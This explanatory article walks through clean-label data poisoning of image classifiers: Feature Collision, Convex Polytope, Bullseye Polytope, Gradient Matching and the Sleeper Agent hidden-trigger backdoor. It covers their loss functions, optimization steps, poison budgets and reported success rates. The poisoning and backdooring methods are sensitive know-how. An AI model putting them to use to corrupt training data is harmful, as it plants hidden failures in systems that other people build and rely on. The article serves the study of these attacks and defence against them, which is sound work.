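# Clean-label data poisoning with and without a trigger: how Bullseye Polytope, Gradient Matching and Sleeper Agent work

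## What do these attacks try to do, and what must the attacker know and control?

Data poisoning attacks a machine-learning model through its training data. The attacker gets some altered examples into the training set but does not tamper with the model itself. The victim trains on this data as usual, and the trained model makes a mistake that the attacker chose beforehand. In a clean-label attack, the altered examples, or poisons, keep labels that a person checking them against the pictures would still call correct. For example, a slightly changed photograph of a ship is labeled "ship".

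These attacks are possible because few people who train models make their own data. Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2021), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, point to Open Images and Amazon Products, datasets of about 9 million and 233 million samples that their makers scraped from a wide variety of sources, many of them unknown. Nobody can check every item in datasets that large, so an attacker can put doctored pictures online and wait for a scraper to collect them.

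These three clean-label attacks target image classifiers. *Bullseye Polytope* (Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues, 2020) attacks victims who adapt an existing network to a new task. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) uses Gradient Matching, which works against victims who train a network from scratch. *Sleeper Agent* (Souri, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) builds on Gradient Matching to plant a backdoor, a weakness that stays dormant until someone adds a particular pattern to the input.

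### How a classifier learns, and from where it starts

An image classifier is a function with a very large number of adjustable parameters, written together as $\theta$. It takes an image, which is a grid of pixel values, and returns a score for each class. Training needs a loss function $\mathcal{L}$, a single number for how badly the scores fit the correct label. The training program draws a small batch of images, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to $\theta$ (the direction in which the loss rises fastest), and moves the parameters a short way in the opposite direction:

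$$\theta^{k+1} = \theta^k - \alpha_k \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(\theta^k)$$

Here $\alpha_k$ is the size of step $k$. One pass through the dataset is an epoch. Geiping and colleagues trained their victims for 40 epochs in batches of 128 images. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training images in ten classes such as frog, ship and truck, that is about 15,600 steps. Each image contributes to the gradient of every batch it appears in, so an attacker who controls some of the images has a small influence on the parameter updates throughout training.

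Most of a network's layers turn pixels into a shorter list of numbers, the feature vector. The last layer is a linear classifier, which separates the classes with flat boundaries in the space of those vectors, called feature space. Distances in feature space do not match distances as a person would judge them. A change to the pixels that is hard to notice can move an image of a ship far enough in feature space to put it next to a frog.

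How much an attacker can plan in advance depends on what network the victim starts with and which layers the victim retrains. In transfer learning, the victim takes a network already trained on a large dataset and adapts it with a much smaller one, the fine-tuning set. If the victim freezes the old layers and trains only a new linear classifier on top of them, this is called linear transfer learning. The feature space stays fixed, so an attacker who has the same network can calculate each poison's position in it. In end-to-end transfer learning, the victim retrains the old layers along with the new classifier, which shifts the feature space somewhat.

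In from-scratch training, the victim starts with random parameters and trains on the full dataset, including the poisons. The attacker has no finished feature space to target, and the poisons help shape the one the victim learns.

### An otter and a patched dog

In one example, Geiping and colleagues wanted a newly trained network to classify a particular photograph of an otter as a Labrador retriever. The photograph came from the validation images of ImageNet, a dataset with more than a million training photographs in 1,000 classes. They altered 0.1% of the training images, changing no pixel value by more than 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. All the altered images were correctly labeled photographs of Labradors. A network trained from random parameters on the altered dataset classified the otter as a Labrador, although the otter photograph was unchanged.

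This is a triggerless targeted attack. The otter photograph is the target image, and Labrador is the intended class, the class that the attacker wants the model to output. Papers also call the intended class the adversarial label, the poison class or, confusingly, the target class. Each poison starts as an ordinary training photograph, its base image. The base images come from the intended class, so the attacker perturbs photographs of Labradors, not otters. Bullseye Polytope has the same kind of goal. In its main experiments, the attacker wanted the model to classify a photograph of a frog as a ship, and the poisons were photographs of ships.

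Sleeper Agent aims at a whole class of images. In Souri and colleagues' example, the attacker wants the network to keep recognising ordinary photographs of dogs, but to classify a dog as a cat when the photograph has a small coloured patch added. Dogs are the source class, cats are the intended class, and the patch is the trigger. The poisons are faintly perturbed photographs of cats. None contains the patch, which makes this a hidden-trigger backdoor.

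Schwarzschild and colleagues observe that the number of target images doesn't fundamentally separate the two kinds of attack, since a triggerless attack could also aim at several targets. The attacks differ more clearly in what the attacker must do after training. Geiping and colleagues describe an attacker who wants a security system that classifies images of luggage to pass one particular bag as safe. Once the poisons are in the training set, this attacker only has to wait. But they must know the target before the victim trains, and a photograph of the same bag from another angle is strictly speaking a different image. With a backdoor, the attacker can choose which dog to use after training, but someone then has to get the patch into the picture.

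### What these attacks are not

Adversarial examples are the best-known way to fool an image classifier. The attacker alters a test image to deceive a model that has already been trained, without changing the training data. Label flipping does change the training data, but it alters the labels rather than the pixels, so a person can spot a wrong label by looking at the image.

Visible-trigger backdoors put the trigger into the training set. In BadNets, the classic case, the attacker stamps a small patch onto a few training images and changes their labels to the intended class. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes BadNets' success rates as near-perfect. Anyone inspecting one of those images would see a coloured square on a mislabelled object.

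Availability attacks lower a model's overall accuracy, so the owner is likely to notice as soon as they test the model on held-out data. Targeted attacks cause no such obvious drop, as Chen Zhu and colleagues pointed out in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019), which introduced Convex Polytope, the direct forerunner of Bullseye Polytope. In Sleeper Agent's CIFAR-10 tests, for example, a ResNet-18, a common mid-sized image network, reached 92.31% validation accuracy when trained on clean data and 92.16% when trained on poisoned data. On ImageNet, accuracy fell further, from 69.76% to 67.84%, but an owner with no clean model for comparison would have little reason to suspect poisoning.

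### One problem on two levels

Both goals fit the same mathematical form. Take $N$ training images $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, and let the attacker add a perturbation $\delta_i$ to $P$ of them. The attacker's problem is then

$$\min_{\delta \in \mathcal{C}} \; \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}\big(\theta(\delta)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta(\delta) \in \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}\big(F(x_i+\delta_i,\theta),\, y_i\big)$$

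The part after "subject to" describes the victim's ordinary training, which looks for parameters $\theta$ with a low loss on the data, including the perturbed images. The part before it describes the attacker's search for perturbations $\delta$ that make the trained parameters also give a low adversarial loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$, a measure of how far the model still is from the attacker's goal. The attacker can influence $\theta$ only through $\delta$. The clean-label condition requires that the labels $y_i$ stay unchanged and that the perturbations belong to the permitted set $\mathcal{C}$. In this set, no entry of any $\delta_i$ exceeds $\varepsilon$ in size, and $\delta_i$ is zero for every image outside the $P$ poisons.

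Only the adversarial loss changes from one goal to the other. For the otter it is the loss on a single image $x^t$ with the intended class $y^{\text{adv}}$ in place of the true label:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}\big(F(x^t,\theta),\, y^{\text{adv}}\big)$$

For the dogs it is an average over the distribution $\mathcal{D}_s$ of source-class images, each with the patch $p$ added:

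$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}_s}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(F(x+p,\theta),\, y^{\text{adv}}\big)\Big]$$

Souri and colleagues estimate this average from source-class images in the training set. The average represents images the attacker has never seen, so the backdoor has to generalise to them, whereas the triggerless attack only has to work on one known image.

If the attacker could add the otter photograph with the label "Labrador", the problem would be easy, a thought from which Gradient Matching sets out. The constraints rule that out, and what remains is hard to solve for a deep network. The natural approach would be to improve $\delta$ by gradient descent, just as the victim improves $\theta$. For that the attacker must know how a change to one pixel of one poison would alter the adversarial loss at the end of training. The pixel acts on that loss only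 through the final parameters $\theta^K$, and those depend on the parameters one step earlier, which depend on the ones before them. Differentiating the training step gives

$$\frac{d\theta^{k+1}}{d\delta} = \big(I - \alpha_k \nabla_\theta^2 \mathcal{L}\big)\,\frac{d\theta^{k}}{d\delta} \;-\; \alpha_k\, \frac{\partial}{\partial \delta}\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}$$

The last term is the direct effect of the perturbation on the current step. The first term carries forward the effects of all earlier steps, each changed by the curvature of the loss at that point. To evaluate the chain exactly, the attacker would have to run the whole training, keep or recompute the network's state at each of about 15,600 steps, and work backwards through all of them. All this would produce only one update of the perturbations, and Geiping and colleagues use 250.

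Even this would give the right answer for only one training run. The victim randomly initializes the parameters, shuffles the images in each epoch, and usually applies random crops and flips, so the victim's training run will differ from the one the attacker differentiated through.

Researchers have solved the two-level problem directly for simpler models such as support vector machines and logistic regression. These models have a single best solution, which makes the effect of changing a training point predictable. For deep networks, researchers have to approximate. MetaPoison, a 2020 attack by Huang and colleagues, backpropagates through two training steps at a time and averages over 24 networks at different stages of training. Geiping and colleagues calculate that it still takes as much computation as 8,893 epochs of normal training, more than 200 times what the victim uses.

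The later attacks avoid simulating the victim's training each time they update the poisons. Bullseye Polytope optimizes only where the poisons lie in feature space relative to the target. Gradient Matching and Sleeper Agent instead use gradient alignment, which shapes the poisons so that their training gradient points in nearly the same direction as the gradient that would serve the attacker's goal.

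### What the attacker knows and controls

To compute poisons, the attacker needs a surrogate model, their own network that stands in for the victim model. How closely it can resemble the victim depends on what the attacker knows. In a white-box setting they know the victim's exact parameters, in a gray-box setting only its architecture, and in a black-box setting neither. When Zhu and colleagues wrote in 2019, researchers had demonstrated clean-label poisoning of deep networks only in the white-box setting. An outsider who posts pictures on the web is unlikely to know the victim's exact parameters, and none of the three attacks assume this knowledge in their main experiments.

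| | Bullseye Polytope (2020) | Gradient Matching (2020) | Sleeper Agent (2021) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | One unaltered image goes to the intended class | One unaltered image goes to the intended class | Any source-class image with the patch goes to the intended class |
| How the victim trains | Transfer learning, linear or end-to-end | From scratch | From scratch |
| Knowledge of the model | Gray-box and black-box | Gray-box, plus a black-box trial on Google's Cloud AutoML | Black-box in the stated threat model; gray-box in the baseline experiments |
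| Knowledge of the data | The data behind the pretrained network; nothing of the fine-tuning set except the poisons | The images to be poisoned, plus a network trained on clean data | The training set, on which the attacker retrains the surrogate |
| Typical poison budget | 5 of 500 fine-tuning images (1%) | CIFAR-10: 1%; ImageNet: 0.05% to 0.1% | CIFAR-10: 1%; ImageNet: 0.05% |
| Perturbation bound, on the 0 to 255 scale | 25.5 | 8 to 32 | 16 |
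| Access at test time | None | None | Adds a patch: 8 × 8 pixels on CIFAR-10, 30 × 30 on ImageNet |

A "black-box" attacker knows nothing about the victim's model but may still have a copy of nearly all the data it will be trained on. In Sleeper Agent, the attacker first trains a surrogate model on the training set and later retrains it on the same set with the poisons included. Such access is plausible when the victim uses a public dataset and much less so when the victim scrapes a private one.

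Gradient Matching requires less, because its calculation uses only the poisons, the target and one trained set of parameters. The ImageNet experiments used a downloaded public network, but that network had learned from the same images that the victim would use.

Aghakhani and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the data used to train the victim's pretrained network. When they trained the surrogate networks on entirely different images from the same source, the success rate against linear transfer learning fell to 20–25%.

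The poison budget, the number or share of training examples that the attacker may alter, looks small in every column, but it is a much larger share of the intended class, because in the standard set-up all the poisons come from that class. A budget of one per cent of CIFAR-10 is 500 of the 50,000 training images, which is a tenth of the 5,000 images in one class. Bullseye Polytope's five poisons are likewise a tenth of the 50 ship images in the fine-tuning set.

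On ImageNet the proportion is far higher because, with 1,000 classes, 0.1% of the dataset equals the size of an average class. If the Labrador class is about average, the attacker in the otter example had to alter nearly every Labrador photograph in the training set, and a budget of 0.05% still means about half a class. An outsider might manage that for an obscure category with few pictures online, but it is hard to imagine for Labradors. Schwarzschild and colleagues also object to percentages because the same percentage can give very different success rates on datasets of different sizes, which makes budgets hard to compare between papers.

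The perturbation bound limits how far each pixel value of a poison may differ from its base image. Pixel values usually run from 0 to 255, so a bound of 8 is about 3% of the range and lets a value of 120 become anything from 112 to 128. The attacker can change every value in the image by up to this amount. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values, so 500 poisons give the attacker about 1.5 million values to adjust.

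Aghakhani and colleagues state their bound as 0.1, on pixel values that run from 0 to 1. They give 0.03 as the equivalent of a bound of 8, and they took their settings from Convex Polytope, whose bound Schwarzschild and colleagues list as 25.5 out of 255. On the 0-to-255 scale, Bullseye Polytope may therefore change each value by up to 25.5, which is larger than the bounds of 8 and 16 and about three times the bound in the otter example.

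At a bound of 0.1, the poisoned images are noticeably noisy, as the authors acknowledge. They report that a bound of 0.03 produces far less noise but lowers the success rate from 42.5% to 33.0%. A numerical bound only approximates what a person would overlook. Souri and colleagues, who use a bound of 16 by default, cite work in which human inspectors picked out poisoned images effectively, so they also run experiments with smaller bounds.

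Sleeper Agent's trigger is visible at test time, as a patch that covers 6.25% of a CIFAR-10 image or 1.79% of an ImageNet image. The attack is called "hidden" only because the patch doesn't appear in the training data. An attacker who can stick something onto an object in front of a camera could get the patch into the image, but one who has no influence over the scene would need a triggerless attack.

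The attack success rate is the share of trials, or of triggered test images, in which the victim model outputs the attacker's intended class. Any other output, including a different wrong class, counts as a failure. In the Sleeper Agent experiments with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the poisoned networks assigned about 85% of the patched source images to the intended class, classified about 13% correctly, and assigned the remaining 2% or so to other wrong classes.

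The definition doesn't specify what to average over, which is one of several reasons why published success rates are hard to compare. For backdoors, Abbasi and colleagues define the rate over test images in general, while Souri and colleagues count only images of the source class. For Gradient Matching on CIFAR-10, Geiping and colleagues draw ten random combinations of target and intended class, make a poisoned dataset for each, and train eight new networks on each dataset. A rate of 80% there means that 64 of the 80 networks classified their target photograph as the intended class. For Sleeper Agent, it would mean that the trained networks classified, on average, 80% of patched dog images as cats.

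## How does Bullseye Polytope surround a target image with poisons?

Bullseye Polytope builds on two earlier attacks on transfer learning, Feature Collision and Convex Polytope. In all three, the attacker perturbs photographs from the class they want the target assigned to, such as ships, so that their features in the pretrained network resemble those of the target, such as a frog. The attacks differ in where they aim to place the poisons relative to the target in feature space.

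In the formulas below, $\phi(x)$ is the feature vector that the pretrained layers compute from an image $x$, $x^t$ is the target image, and $p$ is a poison made from the base image $b$.

### Feature Collision: a poison on top of the target

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, introduced Feature Collision. The attacker looks for an image that a person would call a ship but whose feature vector nearly equals the frog's:

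$$p = \arg\min_{x}\; \|\phi(x)-\phi(x^t)\|^2 + \beta\,\|x-b\|^2$$

The first term is the squared distance between the poison and the target in feature space, and the second is the squared distance between the poison and its base image in pixel space. The constant $\beta$ sets how closely the poison must resemble its base image.

Starting from the base image, the attacker repeats two steps. A gradient step of size $\eta$ changes the pixels to reduce the feature distance, which gives an intermediate image $\hat{x}$. The attacker then blends this image with the base image:

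$$x \leftarrow \frac{\hat{x} + \eta\beta\, b}{1+\eta\beta}$$

A classifier trained on clean data would classify the finished poison as a frog, because its features lie among those of frogs. But the poison is labeled "ship", and with $\phi$ frozen, training can reduce the loss on it only by moving the boundary until the poison falls on the ship side. The target has almost the same feature vector, so it tends to end up on the ship side too.

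Shafahi and colleagues tested this on InceptionV3, a network pretrained on ImageNet, with a new linear classifier that separated dogs from fish. The training set held 900 photographs of each animal and one poison. They ran the attack 1,099 times, each time with a different test image as the target, and it always succeeded. The network assigned the wrong class a median probability of 99.6%, while accuracy on the test images fell by only 0.2 percentage points on average. The poison turned the classifier's boundary by an average of 23 degrees. The attack also succeeded every time when they limited the change in each pixel value to 2 out of 255.

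This was a favourable case for the attacker. The classifier had 2,048 weights and only 1,801 training images, so it could fit every image, including the poison. Shafahi and colleagues caution that a 100% success rate is not generally possible in transfer learning. In *SAGE*, Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026) ran Feature Collision on CIFAR-10 with 500 poisons and gave the attacker the victim's pretrained network. It succeeded in only 15–35% of trials, depending on the perturbation bound. Their training set had 50,000 images in ten classes, which probably left the classifier much less able to fit individual poisons.

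The attack also depends on knowing $\phi$. Another network has another feature space, and two images that coincide in one may be far apart in the other. The obvious remedy is to make $k$ poisons collide with the target in $m$ surrogate networks at once. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, the 2019 paper by Zhu and colleagues, tests this version as a baseline:

$$L_{\text{FC}} = \sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \frac{\|\phi^{(i)}(p_j)-\phi^{(i)}(x^t)\|^2}{\|\phi^{(i)}(x^t)\|^2}$$

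Dividing by the squared length of the target's feature vector keeps a network with large feature values from dominating the sum. Each poison has to match all of the hundreds or thousands of entries in that vector in every surrogate, and optimizing under so many constraints often makes the target visible in the poison. When Zhu and colleagues made poisons from photographs of hooks to attack a photograph of a fish, one poison showed a fish's tail and another showed almost a whole fish, which a person labeling the images would notice. Despite these visible changes, the poisons transferred poorly. The 2020 survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* also describes feature-collision methods as brittle when the attacker doesn't know the victim's architecture and training settings.

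In end-to-end transfer learning, the victim retrains the whole network. Shafahi and colleagues found that the early layers then adjust until the poison's features return to its own class, while the target stays where it was and the boundary hardly moves. To counter this, they used 50 poisons and blended a copy of the target, at 30% opacity, into each base image. This raised the success rate to about 60% in a test with birds as targets and dogs as poisons, but the overlay is hard to call unobtrusive.

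### Convex Polytope: the target inside the poisons' hull

Convex Polytope aims to surround the target with poisons, so no single poison has to match it. A convex combination of several points is a weighted average whose weights are non-negative and add up to one. The convex hull of the points is the set of all their convex combinations. For three points in a plane, the hull is the triangle with those points as its corners, including its interior.

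The attack rests on a fact about linear classifiers: if such a classifier gives all the poisons the label "ship", it gives that label to every point in their hull. To prove this, let $z_1,\dots,z_k$ be the poisons' feature vectors. A linear classifier computes a score $w_r^\top z + v_r$ for each class $r$ and outputs the class with the highest score. For the ship class $s$ and any other class $r$, define the margin

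$$m_r(z) = (w_s-w_r)^\top z + (v_s-v_r)$$

All the poisons have the label "ship" exactly when $m_r(z_j)>0$ for every poison $j$ and every other class $r$. Now take any point $z=\sum_j c_j z_j$ in the hull. Because the weights $c_j$ add up to one, the constant $v_s-v_r$ equals $\sum_j c_j (v_s-v_r)$, and therefore

$$m_r(z) = \sum_{j=1}^{k} c_j\, m_r(z_j)$$

No term in this sum is negative, and at least one is positive because the weights cannot all be zero. So $m_r(z)>0$ for every other class $r$, and the classifier labels $z$ a ship.

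Conversely, if the target lies outside the hull, some linear classifier labels all the poisons correctly but does not label the target a ship. One such classifier has a flat boundary between the target and the closest point of the hull, at right angles to the line joining them. An attacker who wants a guarantee against every linear classifier therefore needs the target inside the hull. If the target is outside, the attack may still work, but that depends on which classifier the victim learns.

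Zhu and colleagues turn this condition into a loss to minimize:

$$\min_{\{c^{(i)}\},\,\{p_j\}}\; \frac{1}{2m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{\big\|\phi^{(i)}(x^t)-\sum_{j=1}^{k} c^{(i)}_j\,\phi^{(i)}(p_j)\big\|^2}{\|\phi^{(i)}(x^t)\|^2}$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad c^{(i)}_j\ge 0,\quad \sum_{j=1}^{k} c^{(i)}_j=1,\quad \|p_j-b_j\|_\infty\le\varepsilon$$

The numerator is the squared distance from the target to a point in the hull, and each surrogate network has its own coefficients for that point. The loss is zero when the target lies inside the hull in every surrogate's feature space. The last condition bounds the perturbation of each poison separately.

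The attacker first holds the poisons fixed while an inner loop searches for the best coefficients for each network. The attacker then holds the coefficients fixed, takes one gradient step on the poisons' pixels, and clips any value that has moved too far from the base image. This cycle repeats up to 4,000 times.

In linear transfer learning, the collision version succeeded at most 50% of the time against each of the eight victim networks that Zhu and colleagues tried. Convex Polytope succeeded nearly 50% of the time or more against most of them, and its poisons showed almost no trace of the target.

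### Bullseye Polytope: the poisons' mean on the target

The Convex Polytope loss is zero whether the target is deep inside the hull or just inside its edge. Suppose three poisons have the feature vectors (4, 2), (8, 2) and (6, 5), and the target is at (6, 2.1), just above the bottom edge of the triangle they form. The target is the weighted average of the poisons with coefficients 29/60, 29/60 and 1/30, so the loss is already zero and gradient descent leaves the poisons where they are.

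The victim's feature space differs slightly from the surrogate's. If the target is 0.3 lower there relative to the poisons, at (6, 1.8), it falls outside the triangle. A classifier with a horizontal boundary at height 1.9 would then label all three poisons as ships and the target as a frog.

The mean of the three poisons is (6, 3). The same shift would move a target there to (6, 2.7), which is still inside the triangle. Any shift shorter than 1 would leave it inside, while a shift of just over 0.1 can move the target at (6, 2.1) outside.

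The attacker can't move the target's features but can bring the poisons to it, for example by lowering all three by 0.9. Aghakhani and colleagues do this by setting every coefficient to $1/k$ in advance:

$$\min_{\{p_j\}}\; \frac{1}{2m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{\big\|\phi^{(i)}(x^t)-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\phi^{(i)}(p_j)\big\|^2}{\|\phi^{(i)}(x^t)\|^2} \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|p_j-b_j\|_\infty\le\varepsilon$$

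The loss is now zero only when the mean of the poisons coincides with the target in every surrogate. The attack no longer has to search for coefficients, which leaves only the gradient step and the clipping. Convex Polytope also starts with equal coefficients, but Aghakhani and colleagues observed that they became uneven from the start, because the search gives larger coefficients to poisons that are already closer to the target.

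The formula resembles the collision loss for several poisons, and Zhu and colleagues had in fact described that loss as Convex Polytope with all coefficients equal to $1/k$. Aghakhani and colleagues correct this. For poisons $z_j$ with mean $\bar z$ and a target $t$, the difference follows from a standard identity:

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\|z_j-t\|^2 = \|\bar z-t\|^2 + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\|z_j-\bar z\|^2$$

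The left side is the collision loss, apart from scaling. Bullseye Polytope minimizes only the first term on the right and does not constrain the second, which measures how far apart the poisons are. With the target at (6, 3), the three poisons in the example have squared distances of 5, 5 and 4 from it, so the collision loss is 14 while the Bullseye Polytope loss is zero. Each poison can therefore stay closer to an ordinary ship, as long as the poisons' deviations from the target cancel out.

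The triangle makes the guarantee look stronger than it is in practice. Five poisons span at most four dimensions, while the feature vector of a ResNet-18 has 512 entries. Almost any shift in the victim's feature space will therefore push the target at least slightly out of the hull. If $e$ is the remaining offset between the target and the weighted average of the poisons, the target's margin becomes

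$$m_r\big(\phi(x^t)\big) = \sum_{j=1}^{k} c_j\, m_r(z_j) + (w_s-w_r)^\top e$$

The attack still works as long as the poisons' average margin outweighs the effect of the offset. The case for equal weights also holds beyond two dimensions. If the victim's network displaced each poison independently by a random amount with variance $\sigma^2$, the variance of their weighted average would be $\sigma^2\sum_j c_j^2$, which is smallest when all the weights are $1/k$. Real displacements are not independent, so the calculation is only a guide, but it explains why relying on one or two poisons is risky.

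Aghakhani and colleagues also offer a more abstract argument, which they acknowledge is not a formal proof. Because training shuffles the data, the victim's prediction depends on the set of poisons and not on their order. By a result known as Deep Sets, any such function of a set can be written as a function of the mean of some feature map over its members. An attacker who controls that mean could therefore ignore everything else about the poisons. However, the feature map in the theorem need not be the $\phi$ of a pretrained network.

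### Dropout, earlier layers and several photographs

Poisons transfer better when the attacker computes them on more surrogates, but memory and time limit how many they can use. Zhu and colleagues got more variety from a small set of surrogates by using dropout, which switches off each neuron with a certain probability and scales up the remaining ones to compensate. Dropout is normally used to regularize training, but here the attacker leaves it on while computing the poisons, so the same surrogate acts as a slightly different network at each step.

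This randomness affects Bullseye Polytope more than Convex Polytope. Many arrangements of poisons enclose a target, but far fewer have their mean exactly on it, and the right arrangement changes with every random draw. This makes the loss fluctuate more and gradient descent converge less easily. Multi-draw dropout reduces the fluctuation. At each step, the attacker computes every poison's features $R$ times in each surrogate, with different neurons switched off each time, and uses the average. Aghakhani and colleagues call the variants with three and five draws BP-3x and BP-5x. They found that extra draws did not help Convex Polytope, so they ran it with one.

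In end-to-end transfer learning, if the poisons surround the target only in the last layer's features, the retrained network can learn to tell them apart, and Convex Polytope's success rate in this form was below 5%. Zhu and colleagues therefore divided each surrogate into blocks and applied the loss to the output of every block. Bullseye Polytope does the same. With $\phi^{(i)}_{1:l}$ for the output of the first $l$ blocks of surrogate $i$, the attacker minimizes

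$$\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{l=1}^{n} \frac{\big\|\phi^{(i)}_{1:l}(x^t)-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\phi^{(i)}_{1:l}(p_j)\big\|^2}{\|\phi^{(i)}_{1:l}(x^t)\|^2}$$

Zhu and colleagues give two reasons why this should help. A classifier that used only the features of an early block would generalize worse, so the target's features there are more likely to lie away from those of the other frogs. The blocks also act as additional, shallower surrogates, which makes the set of surrogates more varied.

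In a further variant, an attacker who cannot predict the exact photograph collects $N$ photographs of the object, for instance from different angles, and replaces the target's feature vector with the average of theirs:

$$\phi^{(i)}(x^t) \;\longrightarrow\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\phi^{(i)}(x^t_n)$$

The number of poisons stays the same. The attacker hopes the poisons will then also surround photographs of the object that were not in the collection.

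### The experiments of 2020

Aghakhani and colleagues reused Zhu and colleagues' setup to compare the two attacks directly. They trained the surrogates and the victims' original networks on the first 4,800 CIFAR-10 images of each class. They took 50 of the remaining images per class as the fine-tuning set, turned the first five ships in that set into poisons, and chose 50 frogs outside the set as targets. For each frog, they made five new poisons and tested them on eight victim networks, which gives 400 outcomes per attack.

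For linear transfer learning, Bullseye Polytope used 18 surrogates, covering six architectures with three dropout rates each. Six of the eight victims shared the surrogates' architectures but had different parameters, and the other two, a ResNet-18 and a DenseNet-121, were black-box tests. For end-to-end transfer learning, it used 12 surrogates from four architectures, so half of the victims were black-box tests. The victims trained for 60 epochs with settings that Zhu and colleagues had chosen to make the victim overfit its 500 images. Overfitting favours the attacker because the guarantee about the hull holds only if the victim fits the poisons.

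| Attack | Linear: gain over Convex Polytope, in percentage points | Linear: minutes for 4,000 iterations | End-to-end: gain over Convex Polytope, in percentage points | End-to-end: minutes for 1,500 iterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convex Polytope | – | 1,002 | – | 1,180 |
| Bullseye Polytope, one draw | not stated as an average | 47 | 18.25 | 15 |
| BP-3x | 7.44 | 88 | 26.75 | 98 |
| BP-5x | 8.38 | 141 | not stated | not stated |

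The gains in the end-to-end column compare the attacks after 1,500 iterations. Those in the linear column are averages over the whole run, so they partly reflect Bullseye Polytope's faster convergence. After 800 iterations in the linear setting, Bullseye Polytope with one draw had a modest lead over Convex Polytope, with a success rate of 42.5% compared with 37.25%.

The advantage was larger in end-to-end transfer learning and held for networks the attacker had not used. BP-3x beat Convex Polytope by about 24 points against three of the four black-box victims. None of the attacks could fool the fourth, GoogLeNet, which both papers attribute to its architecture being too different from those of the surrogates.

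Convex Polytope is slower than Bullseye Polytope almost entirely because it has to optimize the coefficients. Zhu and colleagues had expected that step to take little computation, because each network needs only five coefficients. Aghakhani and colleagues found that it took about 15 of the roughly 17 hours that Convex Polytope needed for one target. The inner loop recomputes the loss at every step and repeatedly forces the coefficients back to non-negative values that add up to one.

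In the linear setting, Bullseye Polytope is 21 times as fast with one draw and 11 times as fast with three. In the end-to-end setting, the recorded times give ratios of about 79 and 12. The paper gives a factor of 36, which matches neither ratio. With ten poisons and 800 iterations, the gap widened, and Bullseye Polytope took 7 minutes compared with 603.

Speed still affects which attack researchers use. On a more recent graphics card, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, measured 100 seconds for one Bullseye Polytope attack and over an hour for one Convex Polytope attack. They needed thousands of attacks, so they left Convex Polytope out.

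Bullseye Polytope differs from its predecessor, Convex Polytope, in using coefficients that are fixed and equal. To find out which of these two properties matters, Aghakhani and colleagues ran the attack with nine other fixed sets of coefficients, ranging from very uneven to nearly equal. The more even sets generally had higher success rates, especially against black-box victims, so fixing the coefficients does not by itself explain the improvement. The researchers measured evenness by entropy, which for five coefficients is highest, at 2.32 bits, when all are equal. Convex Polytope's coefficients settled at about 1.70 bits, roughly the entropy of 3.2 equally weighted poisons.

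To check whether the results depended on the choice of frogs and ships, Aghakhani and colleagues also ran BP-3x on all 90 ordered pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, with five targets per pair. The average success rate in linear transfer learning was 40.83%, compared with 47.25% for the 50 frogs in the main experiment. The intended class made a large difference. The attack succeeded in 209 of 360 cases when the intended class was trucks, but in only 59 when it was aeroplanes.

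Results for single pairs are less reliable. The five frogs in this test were classified as ships in 35 of 40 outcomes, far above the rate for all 50 frogs, while the five ships were never classified as frogs. Much of the variation may come from the particular targets.

Bullseye Polytope tests the variant that uses several photographs on pictures of cars on a rotating platform, taken every three or four degrees. The intended class was "frog" rather than "ship" because the networks already often mistook these cars for ships, and the test included only the 14 cars that the networks recognised at least 90% of the time. In linear transfer learning, poisons computed from five evenly spaced views made the victim networks misclassify 49.56% of the views that the attacker had not used, over 16 percentage points more than poisons computed from a single view. In end-to-end transfer learning, the improvement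 for BP-3x was 12 points. The attack therefore no longer depends on one exact photograph, although this was a mild test because the lighting and background changed little.

In all these experiments, the surrogates and the victim's original network were trained on the same images. When only half of the images overlapped, BP-5x still led Convex Polytope by 9.27 points. When none did, both attacks fell to the 20–25% mentioned earlier, and centring the poisons barely helped. The shift between the two feature spaces had probably become too large for the extra distance from the triangle's edge to matter.

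### Why attacks fail

Even with shared training data, more than half of the attacks with one draw failed after 800 iterations. Loosening the perturbation bound beyond 0.05, on pixel values from 0 to 1, barely helped. The Bullseye Polytope loss stopped falling, and the success rate rose only from 40.43% at 0.05 to 42.5% at 0.1 and 43.25% at 0.3, where the changes would be obvious. This suggests that the failures were not due to the attacker being unable to place the poisons around the targets.

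Adding poisons raised the success rate from 28% with three poisons to 42.5% with five, 49.5% with seven and 57.75% with ten. But the loss was generally no lower with more poisons, so the extra ones did not produce a better arrangement around the target.

Aghakhani and colleagues found that the main cause was the clean part of the fine-tuning set, where some targets have close neighbours in feature space among the correctly labeled frogs. Training lowers the total loss over all the images. If clean frogs outnumber the poisons near a target, the lowest total may come from classifying the whole neighbourhood as frogs and getting a few poisons wrong.

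The victims' accuracy on the poisons supports this explanation. With five poisons, the victims classified only 84.45% of them as ships, so on average they misclassified nearly one poison in each set. The fact about the hull applies only if the classifier gives all the poisons the intended label, so it did not apply to sets with a misclassified poison, however well the attacker had centred the poisons.

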